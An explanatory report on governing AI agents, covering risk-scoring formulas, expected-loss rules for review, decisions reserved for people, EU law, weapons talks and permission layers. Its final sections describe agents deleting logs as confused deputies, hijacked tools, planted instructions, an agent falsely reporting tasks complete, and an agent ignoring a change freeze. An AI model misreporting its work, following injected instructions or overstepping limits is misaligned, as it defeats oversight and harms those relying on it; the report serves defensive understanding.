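Impact runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. The autonomy scale has five levels:

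1. A person approves every action.
2. Actions go ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes.
3. A person reviews the logs each day.
4. The agent refers exceptions to a person, and nobody reviews routine actions.
5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

Each tool adds from 0.5 points for reading internal data to 5 points for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. The total for tools cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

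The cap on tools keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's examples is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Simply adding the tool points to impact times autonomy would give it a score of 32, close to those of agents that execute trades. The capped formula gives it 9.2.

By contrast, the formula gives dangerous tools too little weight. A wire-transfer tool adds only 2 points to the final score, so the impact rating has to account for nearly all of the danger. Even with the maximum impact of 10, an agent with a wire-transfer tool and an autonomy of 2 scores only 14. That puts it in the lowest tier, even though its transfers go ahead unless someone intervenes in time.

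Narayanan and Nagaraj use the tiers to decide how thoroughly to test an agent, not how much authority to give it. Autonomy is an input to their formula, so a company that wants to choose a level of autonomy has to start with the highest tier it will accept and find the most autonomy that keeps the agent within that tier.

Small changes in judgement can move an agent between tiers. In the example inventory, an agent that reports on a bank's capital scores 29.0, just inside Tier 1. Lowering its impact rating from 10 to 9 reduces the score to 26.6, in Tier 2. The inventory's 17 agents are invented, and the simulation tests how failures spread among them, not whether agents with higher scores cause more harm.

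#### Other ways to combine ratings

Averaging can hide a single serious danger. If an agent rates 1 out of 3 on eleven properties and 3 on the twelfth, its average is only 1.17. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* averages twelve such ratings, so it also records the highest one and factors it into the final tier.

Some rules multiply their ratings, so one property can raise or lower the whole result. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for drug development, starts with a base score for the agent's role and multiplies it by factors for reversibility, transparency and impact on patients. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), Xu, Dai and colleagues multiply each action's other risk ratings by its irreversibility, reasoning that a read-only action cannot produce an insurance claim. That reasoning is questionable for an agent that reads secrets, because an attacker may get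 it to reveal them later.

Xu and colleagues tested their score on 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents. It ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network trained on the same kind of records. The score therefore helps predict which runs will fail, but not well enough to justify a fine distinction between two agents.

### Expected loss

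An expected-loss rule compares the resources needed to check an action with the harm that the check would prevent. The idea predates AI agents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* used it to decide whether a person or a machine should detect faults, based on how often each misses faults or raises false alarms and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

For an agent's action, the expected loss without review is

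*L = p[q·c + (1 − q)·d]*

where *p* is the agent's error rate, *q* is the chance of catching an error in time to fix it, *c* is the cost of fixing it, and *d* is the permanent loss if nobody catches it in time. If a review costs *r* and stops a share *h* of errors, it saves *h × L* on average. It therefore pays when

*L > r ÷ h.*

Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes an error in 1% of payments. Staff catch 95% of the errors in time and fix them for $20 each, and the company loses $5,000 on each of the others. The expected loss is 0.01 × (0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $5,000), or $2.69 per payment. A review that costs $4 and stops 80% of errors is worth its cost only when the expected loss exceeds $5 per payment, so the company should not review these payments one by one.

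A wrong change to a supplier's bank details might instead cause a permanent loss of $50,000. That would raise the expected loss to $25.19, well above the cost of review. With the other figures unchanged, review breaks even at a permanent loss of $9,620.

The company can use the same method to decide when to keep the agent out entirely. A change to bank details still has an expected loss of $5.04 after review, and the review costs $4, for a total of $9.04. If a clerk can make the change for $6 with an expected loss below $3, the company is better off leaving the whole job to the clerk.

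#### How much the answer depends on the estimates

An expected-loss rule makes its assumptions visible, but it requires numbers that many companies lack. In the example with a $5,000 permanent loss, lowering the chance of catching an error in time from 95% to 90% raises the expected loss from $2.69 to $5.18, which is enough to make review worth its cost. Few companies could tell 90% from 95% without a careful audit.

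The formula also omits the cost of reviewers blocking good payments. If they block 2% of correct payments and each mistake costs $30, the full cost of a review is about $4.60. The share of errors that reviewers stop can also change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more actions arrive. If the share of errors stopped fell from 80% to 40%, the expected loss would have to exceed $10 before review was worth its cost.

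A more serious problem arises if the errors reviewers catch are the ones staff would have noticed later anyway. In the bank-details example, the estimate that review prevents $20.15 of loss per change assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching errors staff would notice later and errors they would not. In the worst case, the 20% of errors that reviewers miss include all those that would cause permanent loss. Review then saves only the $20 cost of repairing each error it catches, or $0.16 per change. The company should therefore measure how often reviewers stop errors that would cause permanent loss, such as accepting a well-forged request, as well as how often they stop errors overall.

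#### Letting the agent estimate its own error rate

An agent could in principle apply the rule itself, by estimating how likely it is to be right and asking for help when that chance is too low. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, the best cut-off is

*1 − cost of asking a person ÷ cost of an error.*

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

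One study tested eight models on four kinds of decision, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel and whether a lender would approve a loan. The models behaved as if they had very different accuracy cut-offs for acting alone. One acted alone more often than not once its accuracy passed 53%, while two others would have asked for help in most cases even at 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the cut-off. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

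Telling a model the costs and letting it reason helped. GPT-5-mini went from making the cheaper choice 65% of the time to 87%. After training on worked examples, another model made the cheaper choice almost 100% of the time when the prompt stated how accurate its predictions were, but only about 84% of the time when it didn't. These were mostly small, older models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. A company can avoid the problem by calculating the error rate from its own records and having ordinary software apply the cut-off.

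### Three answers for the accounts-payable agent

Applying each rule to the same four actions shows how much the result depends on the rule. For the score, suppose the company wants every action to stay in Tier 3 and rates impact at 1 for reading an invoice, 5 for matching one, 6 for payments up to $5,000 and 9 for changing bank details. For expected loss, it uses the payment and bank-details figures above and estimates losses of $0.01 for reading an invoice and $0.20 for matching one.

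| Action | Ghanem's thresholds | Narayanan and Nagaraj's score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Act within an envelope, because outsiders write the invoices | Act with no review | Act with no review |
| Match invoices to orders | Act within an envelope where fixed rules can check the match, otherwise only advise | Act alone and refer exceptions | Act with no review |
| Pay up to $5,000 to a known account | Get approval, or act within an envelope if the company can cancel payments quickly | Act alone, with a daily review of the logs | Act with no review |
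| Change bank details | Only advise | Make the change after a timeout unless someone objects | Get approval |

The rules all require less control for reading than for changing bank details, but they differ in how much control they require for the risky actions. Under the score, a fraudulent change to bank details would take effect if a clerk was at lunch. The score also doesn't include how long a payment can be undone, so a daily review could come too late.

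Under the thresholds, the agent may only advise on matching vague invoices, because attackers can influence the invoices and no fixed rule can check the match. That is strict, given that a wrong match costs little and a clerk can correct it. Weighing expected loss gives a more sensible answer. It also explains why requiring approval for each payment can be wasteful, whereas IMDA names payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need approval.

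Expected loss is least reliable for bank details, because an average error rate is a poor guide to attacks. The calculation is also close if the review includes a phone call to the supplier and costs $20 instead of $4. Review is then worth its cost only if the expected loss exceeds $25, and the estimate is $25.19. Ghanem's thresholds keep the decision with a person and don't require an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

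### Why categories and multiplied ratings mislead

Thresholds and scores both rely on categories, which discard information. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined tables that combine frequency and severity ratings. Typical tables could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of random pairs of hazards. They could also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a company calls an error rate low if it is below 1% and a loss low if it is below $10,000. A risk with two low ratings counts as low, and a risk with one high rating counts as medium:

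| Error | Rate | Loss | Category | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for undelivered goods | 0.9% | $9,000 | Low | $81 |
| Payment to a fraudster | 0.01% | $100,000 | Medium | $10 |
| Duplicate payment | 5% | $100 | Medium | $5 |

The "low" risk costs the company more than both "medium" risks together. Cox found that the ratings can be worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. That pattern is common because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents.

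Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, as Cox's argument requires, and the low-risk category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the real infections rated medium did carry higher risks than those rated low, and the researchers found wrong rankings only after adding hypothetical cases. They concluded that risk matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them.

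Multiplying ratings is also a problem because the numbers usually express only an order. An impact of 10 on Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale is worse than an impact of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Direct access to a trading system could cause a thousand times the loss of a poor recommendation. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* reports that some assessors avoid combining ratings in tables for related reasons. They found that each multiplication loses information and that the result can look more scientific than the subjective ratings behind it.

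Scores are still useful for deciding which agents in a long list to examine first. A mistake in that order delays an assessment, but a mistake in setting authority can let an agent do something harmful.

### Rare catastrophes

An average can make a ruinous loss look affordable. Suppose one payment in ten million would trigger a chain of errors that costs the company $10 million. This raises the expected loss per payment by only $1, from $2.69 to $3.69. Review still costs more than it saves on average, even though one such chain of errors could bankrupt the company.

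The company also cannot know that the chance is one in ten million. If it has made 100,000 payments without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, catastrophes would add $300 to the expected loss per payment. The records are consistent with both rates, but only the higher one would justify review.

Xu and colleagues address this by adding a charge for the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In their experiment on 1,000 recorded coding runs, a control that intervened only when the avoided loss exceeded the cost of intervening reduced that average by 72%. The runs were real, but they assigned the losses by formula because insurers do not yet have a history of claims for AI agents. They also show that insuring more customers does not spread the risk of a failure that all of them share, such as a faulty model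 update.

Unlike a charge for extreme losses, a daily limit on the agent's payments doesn't depend on estimates of how likely those losses are. The company should therefore set such limits first, then use expected loss to decide which of the remaining actions to review.

### Combinations and the completed allocation

Rules that rate one action at a time miss harm that several actions cause together. According to the standard for risk tables that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, low risks cannot be added to find out how many equal a medium one. Expected losses can be added, but only if one error does not make another worse.

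*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models errors that spread through other unreviewed actions, so the harm per action rises as more actions go unreviewed. In its example, a review costs three times as much as the harm from one isolated unreviewed action, but reviewing about a fifth of actions gives the lowest total cost because errors spread. If they didn't, the lowest-cost choice would be to review none.

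To find dangerous sequences, the company can list which records each action changes and which other actions rely on those records. Narayanan and Nagaraj map dependencies between whole agents, and when one agent fails a test, their system blocks every agent that depends on it directly or indirectly. In their simulation, one failure blocked six of the other sixteen agents. In accounts payable, payments rely on the supplier register and the orders, so write access to either can make a payment dangerous.

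Combining the limits, the expected losses and the check for sequences gives the following allocation:

| Action | The agent's authority | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Acts alone | Read access to the accounts mailbox only |
| Match invoices to orders | Acts alone | A clerk reviews a weekly sample and any invoice with no clear match |
| Make routine payments | Acts alone within an envelope | At most $5,000 per supplier and $50,000 in total each day, no more than the order, and only to accounts that have not changed for 30 days. The bank holds payments until 4 p.m., and a clerk checks a sample at 3 p.m. |
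| Make any other payment | Prepares it for approval | A clerk compares the original invoice with the order |
| Change bank details | Drafts the change but cannot make it | A clerk phones the supplier on a number the company already had |

The 30-day condition covers cases where an account is changed and then paid, even if a clerk has approved a fraudulent change. The daily limit per supplier stops the agent from splitting a large payment into small ones. The payment system itself has to enforce these conditions and compare each amount with the order, because an agent that has matched an invoice wrongly would repeat its mistake when checking the payment.

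The allocation also depends on the agent having only read access to orders. If the company later let the agent create orders, the order-based limit would no longer offer protection, because the agent could create an order to match a false invoice.

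## Decisions reserved for people whatever the risk

Every limit in that allocation depends on an estimate of risk, so the company could relax it if the agent made fewer errors or the bank allowed more time to cancel payments. Other limits apply whatever the risk. Suppose the accounts-payable agent flags a self-employed electrician's invoices as fraudulent, and the company has to decide whether to end the contract. Many people would want the finance director to decide, even if the agent judged such cases more accurately.

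### Four grounds for keeping a person in charge

One reason to reserve a decision for people is accountability. Someone has to explain the decision, correct it if it is wrong and bear the consequences, and a company cannot discipline an agent or take it to court. But accountability does not require a person to make every decision. A finance director already answers for payments that clerks make, and can answer for an agent's payments too if the director set the agent's limits, can see what it did and can stop it.

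The electrician also has an interest in being able to contest the decision, which requires a person who will listen and can change the outcome. The invoices may look suspicious only because new software reused old invoice numbers, which the company's records would not show. The appeal can often come after the agent has acted, but not if losing the contract would bankrupt the electrician before anyone heard it.

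Democratic legitimacy matters where a decision exercises public power, as in taxation, punishment or war. People accept laws they dislike partly because they can vote out whoever made them. An agent does not gain that legitimacy by predicting a law's effects more accurately. This reason for reserving decisions for people mainly concerns who sets the rules, and it has little bearing on tasks such as processing a private company's invoices.

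The last reason to reserve decisions for people is to preserve their skill. People who stop making a kind of decision may lose the ability to make it, and then they can neither check the agent nor take over when it fails. Regular practice may be enough to prevent this, for instance if clerks match one invoice in twenty by hand. This reason is the closest to an ordinary risk argument, since lost skill matters largely because it causes errors later.

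### From a ban on full autonomy to conditions for delegation

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give an agent more control. They would rule out fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, but add that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the kind of human involvement.

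Their proposal restricts a type of system, so it is a poor guide to which decisions people should keep. An agent that writes unrestricted code inside a sealed test environment may make no decisions about people, while a fixed scoring formula that writes no code can determine whether someone gets a loan. Their central argument also depends on risk, so it would weaken if agents became safer. More human control does not always reduce risk, either. Knight Capital's engineers made the router's malfunction worse by intervening.

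Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, looks at the relationship between the user and the agent instead. A technically reliable agent can still act without proper authority, or leave its user unable to supervise it. Mateescu therefore proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation:

| Condition | Question to ask | How delegation in accounts payable could fail |
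|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Can users choose what to delegate and change their minds? | A software update turns on automatic replies to suppliers by default |
| Bounded scope | Are there clear limits on the agent's authority? | The agent starts renegotiating prices because its instructions mention saving money |
| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the agent did and why? | The log shows a rejected invoice but not the reason |
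| Contestability | Can users interrupt, revise, challenge or reverse its actions? | No clerk can reinstate a supplier that the agent removed |
| Preservation of practical human capacities | Do users stay involved enough to understand and judge the work? | After a year, no clerk remembers how to match a part-delivery |

The conditions do not reserve any particular decision for people. An agent that meets all five may act alone, and Mateescu accepts that delegation is often necessary. The fifth condition has the weakest evidence. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, but the survey was not about agents, and an association cannot show that using AI caused the difference.

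The five conditions also mainly protect the user. In accounts payable the user is the company, which could authorize, understand and reverse everything its agent does and still give the electrician no way to object. An organisation that adopts the conditions should therefore ask whether the people affected by its agent's decisions can contest them, as well as whether the user can.

### The case against reserving decisions

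Reserving a decision for people causes harm when they make more mistakes than an agent would. If officials wrongly reject 3% of valid claims for a benefit and an agent would wrongly reject 1%, then with 100,000 valid claims a year, leaving the decisions to officials means wrongly rejecting 2,000 more of them. Knowing that a person made the mistake does little to help a claimant who cannot pay the rent.

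Letting the agent decide claims and officials hear the appeals could make decisions both accurate and open to challenge. If half of the wrongly rejected claimants appealed and officials corrected 80% of those cases, 600 people would remain wrongly rejected, compared with 1,800 if officials had also made the first decisions. This is a strong argument against having a person decide every claim, but the claimants who never appeal may be the ones least able to cope. An agent can also repeat one mistake for everybody in the same position, whereas officials' mistakes tend to vary.

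Comparing how often an agent and a person err assumes that people agree on what counts as an error. They mostly do when a rule states who qualifies for a benefit, but not when a city chooses between a park and a road, or when a company decides whether to forgive a supplier who cheated once and apologised. In such cases, nobody can say that an agent errs less often without first choosing the values by which to judge it, and that choice is a large part of the decision.

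Having a person make a decision in name only can be worse than openly automating it. Mateescu warns that users may remain formally responsible for outcomes while having less of a role in producing them. If an official signs 200 of an agent's recommendations a day, claimants will believe that a person considered their cases, and the official will be blamed for errors that the agent and its designers caused.

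### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should eventually give AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

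Executives at other companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of automating tasks such as driving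 a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also thought that using AI to build more powerful AI might need limits.

Amodei then accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", so the two men's stated positions are close. All of these companies sell automation and compete for the same customers, which gives each a reason to present itself as the one that keeps people in charge.

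Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Some of those remarks fit his distinction. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which could apply to driving. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. The distinction is harder to reconcile with an idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei presented this as one possibility, perhaps based on human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

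The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but incomplete, because many small tasks can add up to a policy. An agent that decides one benefit claim completes a task. If it decides 100,000 claims a year and defines for itself what counts as being unable to work, it determines who receives public support. It would be clearer to ask who sets the rules the agent applies and who can change them.

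### What European law reserves

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contract and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So for many decisions, the law guarantees human intervention afterwards but does not require a person to make the decision. The right belongs to individuals, so a self-employed electrician may be able to use it, but a supplier that is a limited company cannot.

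The word "solely" could let organisations avoid the rule by adding a person who changes nothing, but courts have read it strictly. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in blocking drivers' accounts for suspected fraud.

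People also need to know how a decision was made to contest it. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in that position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, for human oversight. People must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust its output too much, override that output and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to make each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two qualified people must normally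 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only matches and pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

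### Autonomous weapons

The decision to kill is the one people most often want to reserve for humans, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war apply to them. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement on binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The talks took place under a convention that works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision.

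In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

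Earlier drafts show what a reservation might require. The *Rolling text* (2025) from a UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so it did not require a person to approve each strike. Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon could not significantly change those limits by itself, and people would have to be able to deactivate it in time. These limits form an action envelope for the use of force, and a human chain of command would be answerable for the result.

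The expert group's final report, adopted in September 2026, was weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report still affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those properties matter because commanders cannot set sensible limits on a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. Countries also disagree about what the remaining wording means. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says this wording creates no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control".

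The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, for example on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Mills reports Amodei's opposing argument that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies field them first. Both arguments are about consequences, so better sensors or an arms race could strengthen or weaken them. A ban based on the view that a machine should never decide to kill a person would not depend on such developments.

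### Writing a reservation that has an effect

A rule that "a human makes the final decision" is too weak, because people who approve many recommendations often stop checking them. The SCHUFA judgment suggests a better approach, which is to look for the step that in practice determines the outcome and reserve that step. For the electrician, the company could write the rule like this:

1. The finance director decides whether to end a supplier's contract for suspected fraud. The agent may gather documents but may not send the notice.
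2. The director reads the original invoices and hears the supplier's explanation, then records a provisional view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
3. The director can disagree with the agent without needing anyone's permission, and gives the supplier reasons that do not rely on the agent's score alone.
4. While the case is open, the agent may hold the disputed invoice for up to five days but must keep paying the others.

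The fourth term matters as much as the first. If the agent could freeze all payments to the electrician for two months, it might force the electrician out of business before the director opened the file. The agent also influences the result by choosing whom to flag, so the director should sometimes examine suppliers the agent did not flag.

Meeting these terms takes perhaps two hours of the director's time per case. That is reasonable for five cases a month, but 500 would need about six full-time directors, and the company would soon be tempted to shorten the reviews. An organisation should therefore reserve few decisions for people and give those people enough time to make them. For the rest, it can tell those affected that an agent decided and offer them a prompt appeal to someone who can overturn the result.

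## Permission systems that enforce the limits

A finance director can write a rule that the accounts-payable agent may pay each supplier at most $5,000 a day, but the agent could still pay $50,000 unless a permission system blocks the payment. Permission systems work in layers, so if one layer wrongly allows a request, the next may still block it.

### The layers a request passes through

Suppose the agent reads an invoice for $4,000 and asks the payment system to pay it. Six layers can stop this request or a more dangerous one:

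| Layer | What it checks | A request it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is asking, and on whose behalf | A payment request from another program posing as the agent |
| Credentials | Whether the agent holds a valid key or token | A request with a token that expired after yesterday's payment run |
| Tools | Whether this agent may use this function at all | A change to a supplier's bank details |
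| Arguments | Whether the values in the request are within limits | A payment of $6,000, or one to an account that changed last week |
| Sandbox | Which files and programs the agent's code can reach | A script that opens payroll files on the same server |
| Network boundary | Which outside addresses the agent's machine can contact | An upload of the supplier register to an unknown website |

The sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and the network boundary matter most when the agent can run code, because code can try to reach files and websites without going through the agent's tools.

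The checks should run outside the agent, in the payment system or in a gateway that every request must pass through. Otherwise an agent that can write code might change or avoid them. IMDA reports that MSD is building such a gateway and will not enable its higher levels of autonomy until the gateway can enforce policies while agents run.

Several layers also limit the harm when one fails. A thief who steals the agent's token gets past the identity and credential checks but still cannot pay a new account or exceed the daily limit.

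### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

These layers follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have only the access its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or attack. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system should refuse anything not expressly allowed and check authority at every access.

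Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program that does the same thing every time. The developer of a payroll program can list every file it needs. But if a clerk asks an agent to find out why a supplier is angry, the answer could be in the ledger, the contract or an old email. Giving the agent access to all three avoids interruptions to request permission, but leaves it with more access than most of its tasks need.

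*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, uses an invented example to show how an attacker could exploit an agent's permissions. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when the agent goes live. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets them alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

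Agents also often act for several people with different permissions. If an agent has everyone's combined permissions, any of them can use it to do things they could not do themselves. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In another example from the guidance, an agent that installs software updates has wide access to company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

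Sub-agents make it even harder to tell whose authority is in use. An accounts-payable agent might create one sub-agent to read contracts and another to check deliveries. If both use the parent agent's token, the contract reader can make payments, and the payment system cannot distinguish their requests.

### Identity and credentials

IMDA observes that current authorisation systems usually grant fixed permissions, and that authentication systems usually assume a single, unique individual. While better standards develop, it recommends that organisations follow these rules:

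- **Identity.** Each agent has its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation ties it to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and records whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. A central system issues and tracks all the identities, so that staff can remove those no longer in use.
- **Authority.** Permissions cover only what the task needs, end after a set time or session, and are not transferable. An agent that needs more has to follow a defined procedure to get it.
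- **The user's limit.** A user cannot give the agent permissions that the user lacks, and the organisation records what the user delegated.

Suppose the agent may pay up to $5,000 but a junior clerk may pay only $1,000. When the agent acts for that clerk, its limit should be $1,000. This prevents the clerk from using the agent as a confused deputy, but it does little to restrain an agent acting for someone with broad permissions. The finance director may be able to pay any amount, so an agent that inherited all the director's permissions would have far more than it needs. The agent's permissions should therefore never exceed the user's, and its role and task should narrow them further.

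Non-transferable permissions also prevent an agent from passing its token to a helper, so the central system has to issue the contract reader its own read-only token. Because IMDA lets an organisation tie an agent's identity to another agent, the organisation should make sure that each chain of agents ends with a person or department.

ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can steal credentials that never change, are shared between agents or are poorly protected. It also warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can then exploit an approval that should no longer apply. If the director suspends a supplier at noon, a payment system that last checked permissions at 9 a.m. might still pay that supplier at 3 p.m.

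#### Where official guidance stands

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the six agencies' guidance with its partners on 1 May. Besides covering identity and access, the guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep agents out of most payment work, whereas IMDA's framework has a payroll agent as a case study. The stricter advice is sensible for a power station or a defence department, but for a small payment that the company can still cancel, it doesn't account for how much good limits reduce the risk.

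The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet produced finished guidance on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). If the project goes ahead, it will produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

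NIST also plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to single agents and multi-agent systems. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. In October the page had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the gaps that still need work.

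### Why a rules file is not a permission system

Many software teams try to control coding agents with a rules file. This is a page of instructions, usually written in the Markdown text format, that the agent reads before it starts. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a simple filter that blocks forbidden requests.

Dhuri tested four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Each worked with no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length, and with its own permission prompts turned off. Claude Code did programming tasks in 20 small projects and the others in 12, and hidden tests checked their work. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code in advance.

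Three of the agents also had four opportunities to cross a boundary, each in five projects. They could get around a refusal through a forbidden route, take a destructive shortcut, follow a planted instruction, or install an unnecessary package that a project file recommended. The gate covered all of these except the package installation.

| Measure | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
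| Hidden tests passed by Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Hidden tests passed by each of the other agents | 96.0–99.1% | 96.7–97.8% | 95.0–97.9% |
| Runs with a forbidden request, leaving out the package | 3 of 45, all blocked | 2 of 45, all blocked | 7 of 45, with no gate |
| OpenCode runs in which an access token it had found reached the service | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Codex CLI's score fell because two of the rules conflicted. One required certain requests to carry a unique key, so that a repeated request could not take effect twice. Another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI required the key where no task had asked for it, so the hidden tests, which did not send one, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported the task complete although more than half of the hidden tests had failed. The other agents read the same file, and their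 scores fell little or not at all.

The experiment cannot show whether the rules file kept agents from crossing boundaries. An error in Dhuri's script left the gate on, wherever one existed, in both the runs with no file and the runs with the rules file, so nobody knows how many agents would have crossed without it. The difference between three attempts and two is also too small to mean anything. The gate had a perfect record partly because Dhuri knew the forbidden requests in advance and programmed it to block them. It would not have stopped a harmful request that nobody had thought to list.

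The results for Codex CLI are stronger evidence, because they show that agents can interpret the same instruction differently. A payment system that rejects anything above $5,000 enforces that limit for every model, but the effect of an instruction not to pay more than $5,000 depends on how the model interprets it. Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes at Replit was also only an instruction, and it did not protect his database.

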